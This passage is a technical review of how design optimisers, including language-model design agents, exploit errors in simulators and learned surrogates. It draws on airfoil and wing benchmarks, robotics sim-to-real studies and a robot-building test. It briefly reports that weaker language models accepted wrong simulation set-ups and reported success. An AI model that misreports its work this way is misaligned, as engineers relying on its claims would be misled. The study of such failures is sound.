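If the tail of the error is thinner than any exponential and real merit has no upper limit, the expected real merit instead grows without bound. This more hopeful result also needs the error to be independent of merit. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which merit has a standard deviation of one, and the simulator is exact except for designs within one standard deviation of the average, where its error has a standard deviation of two. The error is unbiased at every level of merit and has a light tail. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to middling designs with lucky errors, so the real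 gain can't keep growing. (Kwa and colleagues put its limit at zero, but it works out at one standard deviation, the top of the middling band.)

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails, but that is little reassurance about a physics simulator, where a single bug can produce an error of almost any size.

### Leaving the validated domain

A search that starts inside the simulator's validated domain may leave it. Once the search has exhausted the real improvements near familiar shapes, higher scores come increasingly from unfamiliar ones. The simulator's errors can be larger there, and less of the error cancels when the new design is compared with the old one. The score does not show when this is happening, so it does not steer the optimiser back to the validated domain.

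Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, mapped the performance of a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one, and the high-scoring areas overlapped in one small zone. Over ten searches, the best gaits found in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds in the simulator, but only 411 on the real robot.

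Many gaits in the overlapping zone covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality. The simulator was therefore accurate enough to find a decent gait, but the optimiser selected one whose higher performance existed only in simulation. Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the gap to poor modelling of slipping feet and to unstable gaits, which magnify small errors. They add that most engineers know intuitively where their simulation tools are weak and avoid relying on them there.

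### Drela's airfoils

An optimiser can also exploit a gap between the score and what the designer wants, even if the physics is right. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes an attempt to improve an airfoil, or wing cross-section, that Drela had designed for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. The optimiser minimised drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25, and Drela reports a 13% reduction there. But as the number of free design parameters rose to 40, the range of lift coefficients that had lower drag shrank to nearly nothing, and the new airfoil was, for practical purposes, worse than the old one.

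On this airfoil the laminar boundary layer separates from the surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back, enclosing a bubble of slow air. The mixing as the flow reattaches causes drag. The optimiser added a small bump that filled the bubble. But the bubble moves when the lift changes, and the bump then causes extra drag or an early stall. When Drela scored the airfoil at two lift coefficients, the optimiser added two bumps, and with six it added six.

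Drela found the same pattern in an airfoil for airliner speeds. Optimising it at 74% of the speed of sound cut the computed drag by 37%, but drag rose considerably at lower speeds. An airfoil optimised at four speeds looked like a worthwhile improvement, though it still had a slight bump at each of the four shock positions.

Drela didn't need a physical test to find the fault, because he could compute the drag between the sampled conditions. He blamed how the problem was posed, since the optimiser had correctly solved the problem it was given. The right constraints were also hard to know in advance. Drela added limits on thickness and edge angles only after earlier runs had produced airfoils that nobody could build.

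### Exploited simulator bugs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects cases in which simulated evolution exploited software bugs. In one, the simulator gave small bodies a large time step, the interval between successive calculations. The creatures evolved bodies of only a few cells, and their motion was calculated too coarsely to be accurate. Swimming creatures evolved by the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims also exploited faults in the simulated physics. After the faults were patched, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

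Patching one simulator bug does not stop a search from finding another. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells an experiment in which two teams of learning agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. At first the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever, because the arena had no boundary. The developers added a boundary and a penalty for leaving. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to shove ramps through the corner of the arena, where the seekers could not use them.

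A physical test removes simulator error, but it can still have loopholes if success is poorly defined. Dharna and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a real electronic circuit to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. The winning circuit picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. It earned a near-perfect score because the scoring counted any output that looked stable for two milliseconds.

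### Design agents in 2026

Language-model systems have produced the same kinds of failure. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), Brenner, Dorfman and Platt used one to design solar collectors that stand up from a roof to catch low sun. The language model wrote and revised programs that generated sets of triangular panels. A simulator traced sunlight onto the panels at six-minute intervals over one summer day in Boston, and each design's score was its total energy.

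The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The optics may have been right, but the score did not account for whether the panels were supported. A coding agent identified the problem and added a check that every panel connected to the ground through its neighbours. The next search produced stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. At that scale the ray tracer failed to register some solid surfaces, so light passed through panels that should have blocked it, and several panels could collect the same light.

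After further patches, the best design with the same panel area as a human-designed open cube collected 2.9% more energy than the cube in simulation. Brenner and colleagues, together with their coding agent, had checked the designs for violations of physics, but they could remove only the exploits they noticed. Smaller errors of the same kind could easily account for part of the gain, and the researchers did not compare the new designs with physical measurements.

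A known physical limit can be used to catch some false scores automatically. In *NeutronGym* (2026), where agents design instruments that steer neutron beams, a conservation law sets an upper bound on intensity, so any score above the bound must be wrong. An overrated design can still go undetected if its score is physically possible. *NeutronGym* also argues that its reward "cannot hallucinate" because a ray tracer computes it. That rules out invented results, but Brenner and colleagues' simulator was also a ray tracer and had errors to exploit.

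Running fewer simulations limits the optimiser's curse, because the best of 15 random draws averages only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that used only 15 simulations to redesign a magnesium stent, a tube that holds a blood vessel open. The agent changed about 1,650 values in the computer model and lowered the strain score by a third, a gain about ten times the noise from rebuilding the model. But that noise measures repeatability, so it would not reveal an error that recurs in every rebuild. A person still had to set up the simulation, because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

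### Defences during the search

Drela's remedy was to score each design at more operating conditions. Drela argued that the number of conditions should grow in proportion to the number of design parameters, because each extra parameter lets the optimiser shape finer details. Computing time grows in the same proportion, so a WingBench wing scored at one condition for each of its 38 parameters would take about 25 hours to simulate instead of two.

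Later methods try to get better results from fewer flight conditions. In *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Padula and Li choose each search step to reduce drag across a range of conditions without increasing it much at any of them. *Probabilistic Approach to Free-Form Airfoil Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty* treats the flight condition as random and minimises expected drag. Both methods address Drela's problem, but neither removes errors that the simulator makes at every condition.

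Adding random noise, as in the Khepera experiments, makes it harder for a search to depend on a precise error, but too much noise can backfire. The main drawbacks are the extra simulation needed to average the noise out and the work of choosing it. Mouret and colleagues point out that there is no general method for deciding what to make noisy and by how much, and that the choice is especially hard for legged robots. Simulated noise may also have the wrong structure. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* found that readings from real sensors partly rise and fall together, while simulators commonly give each sensor independent noise. Hasselmann and colleagues' networks failed on real robots even though every method in the study had used noise and random starting positions.

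Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physical parameters, such as mass and friction, to find a design that does well on average across many versions. Each version requires its own simulation. Muratore and colleagues show that the simulation optimisation bias falls as the number of versions grows, and they stop training once an estimate related to it is small enough. Their controllers balanced a ball on a real plate and a pendulum on a real cart without further training. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that a controller trained this way can come close to the best possible one if the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly enough.

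These methods work best if one version of the simulator is close to reality. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *PolySim* that varying parameters explores only a narrow region around one simulator's physics. For example, an engineer could vary the constants in a RANS turbulence model, but every version would still approximate all the eddies.

A penalty for uncertainty lowers the score of a design whose simulated result may be wrong. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version, which shrinks each estimate towards the average. In the normal case, this means multiplying the apparent gain by σr² / (σr² + σe²). This makes the claimed gain realistic, but it can change the winner only if σe varies between candidates. If σr is 2 counts, an unusual wing with an apparent gain of 8 counts and a σe of 4 has an expected real gain of 1.6 counts, while a familiar wing with an apparent gain of 5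 counts and a σe of 1 has an expected real gain of 4. σe is hard to know, because engineers estimate it from past physical tests and have the fewest of those for unusual shapes.

Another penalty keeps the search close to a known design. Language-model training often limits how far a system departs, on average, from its original behaviour, and Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when errors have heavy tails. A system can stay within the limit by behaving normally nearly all the time and occasionally producing something with an enormous false score. Limiting how far each design can depart from the known one prevents this, but it also excludes good designs that are very different.

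Restricting what the search can build has a similar drawback, but it worked for Hasselmann and colleagues. Chocolate, a method that assembled controllers from prewritten behaviours such as "stop" and "move towards the light", did about as well as the evolved networks in simulation and significantly better on real robots.

A second simulator can check the winner after the search. If its errors are independent of the first simulator's, its expected score for the winner equals the real gain. In the example with 1,000 candidates, it would give about 4.6 counts on average, showing that the first simulator's 9.2 was too high. The search could instead use the average of both scores throughout, which requires running both simulators on every candidate. If both have the same error spread, the expected real gain rises from 4.6 to 5.3 counts, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only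 to 4.7. Many CFD programs probably have correlated errors because they share a turbulence model.

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, tested this defence on 1,021 controllers with known performance on real robots. They compared predictions from the simulation model used to design the controllers with predictions from a second model. The median squared relative error was 1.0 for the design model and 0.26 for the second model. The second model was much less useful for choosing between designs than for predicting performance. It picked the better of two controllers 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the design model and 50% by chance. It was also not fully independent of real data, because Ligot and Birattari had earlier tuned it to reproduce performance drops seen on real robots.

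Lei and colleagues trained a humanoid robot controller on three simulators, and its success rate in a fourth was 52.8% higher than that of a controller trained on one. They also ran the three-simulator controller on a real robot without further training. Their proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller sim-to-real gap assumes that reality is closer to some mixture than to any single simulator. That assumption can fail if all the simulators are wrong in the same direction.

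Koos and colleagues developed the transferability approach, which uses a few physical tests to learn where the simulator can be trusted. Mouret and colleagues describe a search for a gait for a four-legged robot that aimed for both a high simulated score and a high predicted match between simulation and reality. Every 20 generations, the program picked the gait most different from the others and tried it on the real robot. It used the difference between the real and simulated paths to update its predictions for all the other gaits. Predicting the mismatch can be easier than predicting performance, since a simple rule such as "fast, jerky gaits do not transfer" may be enough.

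With about ten real trials, this approach found gaits that performed almost the same in simulation and reality. They outperformed gaits from all the alternatives on the real robot, including a direct search on the robot with 20 trials. They still fell short of the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres, because the search avoided regions where the predicted simulator error was high. The problem was also easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. Each trial took ten seconds on an existing robot, whereas each new wing shape would need its own wind tunnel model.

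## Learned surrogates and their failures during design search

The transferability search used about ten robot trials to find out which simulated gaits to trust. Wing designers have to ration the simulations themselves, because CFD is too slow to run on every wing in a search of thousands. They screen candidates with a learned surrogate and run CFD only on the designs that look best, but an optimiser can exploit the surrogate's errors just as it exploits the simulator's.

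### Training a surrogate

The surrogate in WingBench is AeroTransformer, a neural network trained on simulated airliner wings (Yang, Gholami and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*). The wings come from SuperWing, a public dataset of 4,239 shapes. Its makers ran RANS simulations of each wing at eight random combinations of speed and angle of attack and kept the 28,856 results that converged. The simulations took four months on two computing nodes. *SuperWing* (2025) proposes that engineers train a model on this data once and then adapt it to more complex shapes, such as a wing with an engine housing, for which thousands of simulations would take far more computing time.

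The network takes in a 256 by 128 grid of points on the wing's surface, the speed, and the angle of attack. It predicts the pressure and friction at each point, and a program adds these up to get lift and drag. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the CFD results.

Predicting the surface flow first made the model much more accurate on wings it had not seen. Its average drag error was 0.8 counts on its training wings and 1.2 counts on unseen wings. A version that predicted lift and drag directly also averaged 0.8 counts on its training wings, but its error rose to 6.0 counts on unseen ones.

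The unseen wings were still generated in the same way as the training wings. For a harder test, Yang, Gholami and colleagues simulated 288 variants of the Common Research Model wing, which they described with 153 shape parameters instead of 37. With a few dozen of these simulations as extra training data, the average drag error was about 4.5 counts. It fell to 3.4 counts with 450 simulations and 1.7 with the largest sets. An engineer looking for a gain of 5 counts might accept an average error of 1.7, but that average is for randomly sampled wings, not the ones an optimiser would choose.

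### Two gaps instead of one

Let u(x) be the surrogate's score for a design. Its error relative to the built design is

u(x) − r(x) = [u(x) − s(x)] + [s(x) − r(x)].

The first bracket is the gap between surrogate and simulator, which one more simulation can measure. Measuring the second, the simulator error e(x), requires a physical test. If a wing has a lift-to-drag ratio of 24 according to the surrogate, 22 in CFD and 20 in flight, a CFD check reveals half of the surrogate's total error.

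Selection inflates both the surrogate's error and the CFD error. In the earlier example of the optimiser's curse, the best of 1,000 candidates had an apparent gain of 9.2 counts, of which 4.6 were real. Suppose a surrogate adds its own independent error, also with a standard deviation of 2 counts. The apparent gain rises to 11.2 counts, but a CFD run on the winner would show 7.5 on average, and the built wing would gain only 3.7. The CFD figure is closer to the real gain than the surrogate's, but still about twice as large as the real gain.

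Another fault of surrogates is that, unlike most simulators, they give a score to any shape. If a surrogate is trained only on converged simulations, its training data contains no shapes that CFD could not mesh or solve, so it may give such a shape an excellent score.

### Searching with the surrogate alone

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) compares eight optimisers, three of them driven by language models, on aerodynamic design. The benchmark has 103 tasks in eight categories, from airfoils to cars and whole aircraft. The optimisers search with surrogates, and in most categories a slower simulator can check the final designs.

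Gains found with surrogates held up best for airfoils. NeuralFoil is a surrogate trained on tens of millions of runs of XFOIL, a conventional airfoil program that takes about half a second per run. When optimisers minimised drag over several flight conditions, NeuralFoil and XFOIL differed by at most 2.67% on the best designs. When they maximised the lift-to-drag ratio at one condition, the difference was about 9% for the best design and up to 18% for some others. This fits Drela's finding that single-condition optimisation is easier to exploit than multi-condition optimisation.

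Those results also depended on a confidence threshold. NeuralFoil outputs a confidence score for each airfoil, and the single-condition task required a score above 0.90. Without such limits, optimisers moved to meaningless shapes with predicted lift-to-drag ratios of 400 to 700, where the confidence score fell towards zero.

The car surrogate had an average error of only 2.4% on ordinary test cars, but every optimiser exploited it, producing cars with very low predicted drag and rear ends that drooped towards the road. One had a predicted drag coefficient of 0.065, when production cars rarely get below 0.2, and 16 of its 20 shape parameters were at or near their limits. An automatic check passed this figure because it accepted anything from 0 to 1.5, but a language model that reviewed the parameters and flow images flagged the design. ShapeBench can't check these designs in CFD because the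 original simulations used software under a restricted licence.

Patching the problem did not help much for a blended-wing aircraft, whose body and wings form one continuous shape. When set to minimise total drag, the optimisers produced a stubby aircraft with an aspect ratio (span squared divided by wing area) of about 1. The surrogate predicted a drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004 for it, compared with 0.027 for a reference design. This is impossible under classical wing theory, which puts the minimum drag coefficient due to lift at about C_L²/(πA), where A is the aspect ratio. At a lift coefficient of 0.206, this is 0.013 before any friction.

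Fazliani and colleagues then required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5. The optimisers moved to a different extreme shape, with a predicted drag of 0.006 to 0.007. The theoretical minimum there is 0.0054, so the prediction leaves almost nothing for friction on a whole aircraft. Fazliani and colleagues conclude that changing the objective only shifted which corner of the design space the optimisers exploited.

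*TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated process for designing compressor blades that leaves the computationally intensive check until the end. A language model coordinates several agents. One generates blade shapes, each described by 21 numbers, from a written request. Others score the shapes with a surrogate, optimise them, and check the results with CFD and a structural strength calculation. The whole process takes about 30 minutes with parallel computing.

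Du and colleagues report that the targets, generated blades and CFD results agreed on flow rate, pressure ratio and efficiency, with an R² above 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement). They also report that optimisation raised efficiency by 1.61% and pressure ratio by 3.02% over the initial design. The R² is weak support for gains of that size, because across blades that differ widely it can be high even if the typical error is larger than the difference between two good blades.

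### WingBench: using CFD during the search

WingBench lets a search update using CFD results as it runs, with an allowance of 4,096 surrogate scores and 32 CFD evaluations. Yang and colleagues recorded an average of 30.4 processor-core hours per timed CFD evaluation, compared with about one second for a surrogate score. At those rates, the full allowance of surrogate scores takes a little over an hour, and the 32 CFD evaluations take about two and a half days on a 16-core machine. Running CFD on 4,096 wings would take the same machine about 324 days.

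Failures used up much of this allowance. Of the 4,009 requests that returned no score, 557 failed a mesh-quality check, 2,173 ended when the meshing program stopped, 1,251 ended in a time-out or error in the flow calculation, and 28 had other causes. AeroTransformer often predicted high scores in the regions where CFD was unreliable.

Yang and colleagues tried to predict the failures by training three standard classifiers on SuperWing's records of successful and failed simulations. They measured the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random failed design as riskier than a random successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On SuperWing designs left out of training, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.71. On 3,840 designs that optimisers had proposed, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, and at the lowest lift target it was never above 0.52. A classifier that beats chance on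 sampled wings may therefore do no better than chance on the wings a search proposes.

Three versions of CMA-ES show what CFD feedback adds. The first completed its surrogate search and then ran CFD on the 32 best wings in order. The second kept a fixed list of 64 wings from the surrogate search and used each CFD result to choose which one to test next. The third used CFD results to adjust which new wings it proposed. Yang and colleagues also tested differential evolution with the same feedback as the third version; this method creates candidates by combining existing ones. SMAC3, a Bayesian optimiser that fits a statistical model to past results, used CFD alone.

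| Method | Low load (lift coefficient 0.15) | Nominal load (0.41) | High load (0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no feedback | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10; 33.2 | 5 of 10; 32.1 |
| CMA-ES, feedback reorders a fixed list | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10; 33.2 | 5 of 10; 32.1 |
| CMA-ES, feedback changes proposals | 6 of 10; 16.8 | 10 of 10; 33.0 | 10 of 10; 31.6 |
| Differential evolution, feedback changes proposals | 10 of 10; 17.5 | 10 of 10; 31.1 | 10 of 10; 27.1 |
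| SMAC3, no surrogate | 9 of 10; 10.6 | 7 of 10; 17.0 | 6 of 10; 12.8 |
| Language-model agent | 9 of 10; 18.2 | 10 of 10; 33.0 | 9 of 10; 30.4 |

*Valid final recommendations and their mean lift-to-drag ratio after 32 CFD evaluations (Yang and colleagues).*

Reordering the list did not increase the number of valid recommendations, probably because many wings on the list shared the same fault. Changing the proposals helped, and at nominal load 77% of that version's CFD requests returned a score, compared with 26% and 27% for the other two versions. The other two had a slightly higher lift-to-drag ratio, but this is misleading because it excludes the six in ten runs that ended without a valid wing.

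SMAC3's low scores suggest that the surrogate is valuable, but the comparison exaggerates its value. SMAC3 had 32 evaluations to search 38 dimensions, and it lacked the 62 earlier CFD results that the other optimisers started with.

The agent in the table used the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and chose its own methods. It had the best results at low load, matched the best reliable optimiser at nominal load, and fell short of it at high load. This isn't a fair ranking of agents against optimisers, because the agent could study the SuperWing data but did not get the 62 earlier results, it used only about half of its surrogate allowance, and total computing time was not matched.

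Agents had a clear lead before the first CFD evaluation. Of their 90 initial recommendations, 64 were valid, compared with 7 to 13 out of 30 for each optimiser that used a surrogate. Access to the earlier wings may have kept the agents closer to shapes that work.

An agent that wrote a reflection after each result and one that compared four plans before acting did not consistently outperform a less structured agent. After four CFD evaluations, all three gave valid recommendations in at least 28 of 30 runs. The unstructured agent had the best mean lift-to-drag ratio at nominal and high load, but only its 1.8-point lead over the planning agent at nominal load was clearly larger than chance would explain.

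All these comparisons treat a RANS calculation as the truth, because nobody built any of the wings. Repeating an evaluation gave the same valid-or-failed outcome in 800 of 809 cases, which is evidence that the scoring is repeatable but not that it is accurate. Results for the high-load task may be the least trustworthy, because it requires a lift coefficient of 0.66 at up to 85% of the speed of sound. At the seventh Drag Prediction Workshop, different programs' results for the Common Research Model began to differ at a lift coefficient of around 0.6. This comparison is rough, since the shapes and reference areas differ.

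The failures also depend on numerical settings. Yang and colleagues reran 1,913 failed shapes with SuperWing's original meshing program, and 1,912 failed again. When they increased the number of mesh layers from 81 to 129, 605 of the shapes produced an acceptable mesh. An optimiser that learns to avoid failures is therefore partly learning the limits of one set of mesh settings, and may avoid some good wings as a result.

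### Multifidelity search step by step

Multifidelity search combines low-compute and high-compute evaluations of the same designs. The version of CMA-ES that changes its proposals runs for 32 rounds. In each round, it screens 128 candidates with the surrogate, runs CFD on one wing, and uses the result to correct its model.

To choose the wing for CFD, it could simply take the highest surrogate score. But a wing with a score of 34 and a 30% chance of a valid result has an expected value of only 10.2 if a failure counts as zero. A wing with a score of 32 and a 90% chance has an expected value of 28.8. WingBench's rule builds on this idea:

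m(x) = log p(x) + log u(x) + δ(x) + σ(x)/2 + H(p(x))/10.

Here p is the estimated chance that CFD returns a score, and δ is the predicted logarithm of the ratio between the CFD and surrogate scores. The first three terms sum to the logarithm of the expected corrected score. The last two terms favour wings from which the search would learn more. The uncertainty in δ is σ, and H is largest when CFD is equally likely to return a score or fail.

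After each CFD evaluation, the program refits p and δ. A valid score updates both, while a failure updates only p. The same correction can be wrong for a very different wing, so many multifidelity methods add a trust region, a limit on how far the next design may be from the best confirmed one. The size of the region depends on how well the last prediction held up:

ratio = (gain in CFD) / (gain predicted by the corrected surrogate).

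If the ratio is close to 1, the method accepts the new design and may enlarge the region. If the ratio is small, it shrinks the region, and if the CFD score got worse, it also returns to the old design.

Two agent runs in WingBench show how this rule would work, although the agents weren't following it. In one, the surrogate predicted a gain of 2.94 between the first two wings (from 32.76 to 35.70), but the CFD score rose by only 1.09 (from 32.06 to 33.15), so the ratio of actual to predicted gain was 0.37. The agent then penalised designs for their distance from the SuperWing data, which works like a soft trust region, and its next wing reached 33.40. In the other run, the surrogate predicted a gain of 0.78 but the CFD score fell by 0.30, so a trust-region method would have rejected the step.

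A tight limit can also prevent a search from finding anything new. *AeroJEPA* (2026) describes a search that changed a neural network's internal representation of a wing instead of the shape itself. A trust region and the range of lift-to-drag ratios in the SuperWing dataset both restricted the search, which ended with a wing that resembled an efficient one already in the dataset.

### What the convergence guarantees cover

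Trust-region methods come with mathematical guarantees, and a simple version of the argument shows what they promise. Let c be the best confirmed design. Correct the surrogate so that its value and slope at c match the simulator's:

û(x) = u(x) + [s(c) − u(c)] + [∇s(c) − ∇u(c)] · (x − c).

If both functions are smooth, û and s differ by at most κΔ² within a distance Δ of c, where κ is a constant. If the slope at c isn't zero, the best step of length Δ has a predicted gain of about |∇s(c)| × Δ. The ratio of the error to that gain is at most about κΔ/|∇s(c)|, which goes to zero as Δ shrinks, so a small enough step improves the simulated score. The search can keep improving until the slope reaches zero, normally at a local optimum of the simulator.

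The slope is practical to compute in CFD programs that support the adjoint method. The method computes the slope with respect to every design variable at once, and its computing time depends only weakly on the number of variables.

The guarantee is about s, the costly simulator, and does not involve r at all. Since s = r + e, a zero slope in s means that

∇r(x) = −∇e(x).

Moving the design away from the simulator's optimum can still improve the real wing if the simulator's error falls in that direction. The optimiser cannot find this direction from simulated scores, but physical measurements can supply it, as a later section explains.

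The guarantee also requires that the simulator's output vary smoothly and that every request return a score, conditions that real design problems may not meet. About 60% of WingBench's requests returned no score. The guarantee is also only for reaching a local optimum, not the best wing overall, and only in the long run, which may mean far more than 32 evaluations.

### Weak baselines

The case for surrogates depends on their speed, which researchers have often exaggerated. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and related problems. They found that 60 of the 76 papers claiming to beat a standard numerical method had used a weak baseline. Some had chosen a slow conventional method when a faster one existed. Others had compared a quick, rough network with a solver running at much higher accuracy than necessary.

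Newer work compares more methods under common rules. For example, Yang, Gholami and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same wings. An early version of AeroTransformer had an average drag error of 2.1 counts, against 2.6 to 11.7 for the others. Such comparisons help an engineer choose a network, but they don't show that using one takes less computation than optimising directly with CFD.

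A surrogate like AeroTransformer saves computing time only if engineers reuse it across many projects. Adapting it to the Common Research Model took 450 simulations, which ran for 30.4 hours on 160 processors. Yang, Gholami and colleagues say this is comparable to one optimisation run with the adjoint method, so optimising a single wing directly might take no more computing than generating the adaptation data. The original training data took far more. SuperWing's 28,856 simulations would be enough to test about 9,600 wings at three speeds each, which equals the CFD allowance for 300 WingBench searches.

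ShapeBench's surrogate for an uncrewed combat aircraft is about 1,600 times as fast as CFD. That figure excludes the 3,570 simulations used to build the surrogate, which saves computation only after it replaces more than that many new simulations. A language-model optimiser achieved the best lift-to-drag ratio on this aircraft, as scored by the surrogate. The surrogate's typical errors were about 16% for surface pressure and 17% to 31% for friction, so some of the optimiser's lead may come from those errors.

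ShapeBench also shows that a win on one task is weak evidence that an optimiser will do well on others. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.013, where 1 means identical rankings of the optimisers and 0 means no relationship. Bayesian optimisation and particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates through the design space together, were the best methods on two categories of task but among the worst on the combat aircraft, where the language-model methods did well.

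Most of these comparisons still leave out the strongest conventional approach, the adjoint method. ShapeBench includes it only for airfoils, and WingBench does not include it at all. Yang and colleagues say their results therefore do not show that any of their methods can compete with current aerodynamic practice.

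## What happens when simulated designs are built

Nobody built the wings that the optimisers in WingBench recommended, so its results cannot show how much of each gain was simulator error. Small robots are much cheaper to build than wings, and several research groups have built robots designed by optimisers or design agents. Most built only one or a few of the best designs, but one group built every design that passed its simulated test, so it could count the false passes.

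### A robot-building test for design agents

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam et al., 2026) gave four design agents a stock of about 3,000 brick-style construction parts, including motors, gears and wheels. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In each task, an agent designed a small robot to cross an obstacle and wrote a list of timed motor commands to drive it. The robots had no sensors and nobody steered them, so they could not correct their course if they drifted.

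The ten obstacles were a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each came at three levels of difficulty. An agent had 30 simulations to find a robot that passed. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add up to four copies of one 3D-printed part it had designed. To pass, the simulated robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds. It had to do this from the planned start, from one shifted by 1 millimetre and from one delayed by 50 milliseconds.

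The agents ran 16,427 simulations of 12,774 distinct robots. The researchers built 135 robots by hand and estimate that building, repairing and testing them took 240 hours.

The agents depended on feedback from the simulator. When each language model had to submit a single design with no feedback, it passed at most two of the 30 tasks. With the simulator, the agents passed between 16 and 24.

### The first fifteen robots

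The simulator used MuJoCo, a common physics program for jointed rigid bodies. In the first version, the researchers based friction, joint strength and motor power on public data about the parts and on estimates. Fifteen agent designs passed in this version. The researchers built all 15, and all 44 tries on the real courses failed. With only 15 robots, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends up to 22%, but even at that rate, passing in simulation would be a poor guide to success on a real course.

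The films of these runs showed tyres slipping, long frames sagging, joints pulling apart, gears lifting out of mesh and loads shifting on slopes. Some of these problems came from wrong values in the simulator. The first simulator set the holding torque of a friction pin, a small peg that joins two beams and resists turning, at 24.5 newton-millimetres, but a bench test measured about 4.5.

Other failures came from physics missing from the simulator, which changing its existing parameters would not have fixed. For example, the battery box came off the robot on a real ramp. The first simulator did not model stud joints releasing under load, so a few studs could hold any weight in simulation.

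Opus 5.5 then revised the simulator using bench tests it had requested and videos of real runs. The revised simulator matched the outcomes of 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 that Opus 5.5 had not used for fitting. Those 10 runs had still influenced which changes it kept, so they were not a fully independent test.

### How many simulated passes held

The four agents then each attempted all 30 tasks in the learned simulator, and 86 of the 120 attempts passed. Of those 86 robots, 57 (66%) crossed the real course. The rate was 77% at level 1 (30 of 39), 68% at level 2 (19 of 28) and 42% at level 3 (8 of 19). The level 3 figure is rough, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 64%.

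The rise from none to 66% compares two different sets of designs, but it is far too large to be chance. The learned simulator still did worse on these robots than on the ten validation runs. One likely reason is that the agents had searched for robots that would pass in this particular simulator. The new robots also used mechanisms that were not in the films.

The real test was more lenient than the simulated one because a robot needed only one success in up to three tries, but the extra tries made little difference. At levels 1 and 2, 68% of individual tries succeeded and 73% of designs succeeded at least once. If each try had an independent 68% chance of success, about 97% of designs would have succeeded at least once in three tries. Most failures must therefore have recurred on every try, which suggests a fault in the design or in that particular build.

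The failures were also concentrated on a few obstacles.

| Obstacle | Robots built | Robots that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, gap with a drop, ramp, U-turn | 25 | 0 |
| Seesaw, bumps | 14 | 2 |
| Bridge | 8 | 3 |
| Steps | 7 | 4 |
| Wall | 6 | 4 |
| Rope | 7 | 5 |

*Robots at levels 1 and 2 that had passed in the learned simulator, counted from the task-by-task results of Nehme and colleagues.*

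The rope, wall and steps account for 13 of the 18 failures but only 20 of the 67 robots. On these obstacles a robot must grip a cord or pull itself over an edge, so the outcome depends on friction at a few contact points. Crossing a gap depends more on the robot's length and balance, which a simulator can compute from the geometry and the masses. The ramp also tests grip and had no failures, but the count includes only the easiest ramp because no agent passed the second level in simulation.

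The overall rate of 73% is too optimistic for a robot that has to climb and too pessimistic for one that has to span a gap. Aircraft simulators are similarly uneven, since they are reliable in cruise but unreliable near stall.

### Why the robots failed

Most of the failed robots stalled at a step, an edge or a wall, fell off, tipped over or ended up hanging beneath the cord. Nehme and colleagues attribute the failures to lopsided assembly, differences between the simulated and real courses, overly tight gear trains, flexing frames, parts working loose and timing.

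Several of these causes are not faults in the simulator's physics. The simulator models the robot in the design file, with every part exactly in place, but a person pressing more than a hundred pieces together builds a slightly different robot. The researchers built each design only once, so they could not separate assembly errors from simulator errors. An engineer would have to build several copies of one design to measure how much r(x) varies between them.

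Robots with fewer pieces tended to do better. In a random pair of one robot that crossed and one that failed, the one that crossed had fewer pieces about 67% of the time. This may be because each extra joint adds a way to fail, but harder obstacles may also require larger robots. The median passing robot used 114 pieces, while the passing robot with the fewest pieces on the same task typically used well under half as many. No task rewarded easy assembly, so the agents had no reason to use fewer pieces.

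### One round of redesign

When a robot failed at level 1 or 2, the agent that had designed it learned of the failure and received videos of the real and simulated attempts. The agent wrote down where the two differed and whether it blamed the design, the simulator or the build. It could make a small correction to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the robot then failed in simulation too. It then redesigned the robot, and the researchers built the new version and tested it on the same course.

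This cut the failures from 18 to 5 and raised the share of designs passing in simulation that also passed when built from 73% to 93%. In one case, Opus 5.5 had designed a robot with spoked wheels that crossed the bumps in simulation but spun against a ridge on the real course. Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction of hard plastic on the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then failed as well. The redesigned robot used whegs, which are wheels with legs in place of a rim, and it crossed the bumps.

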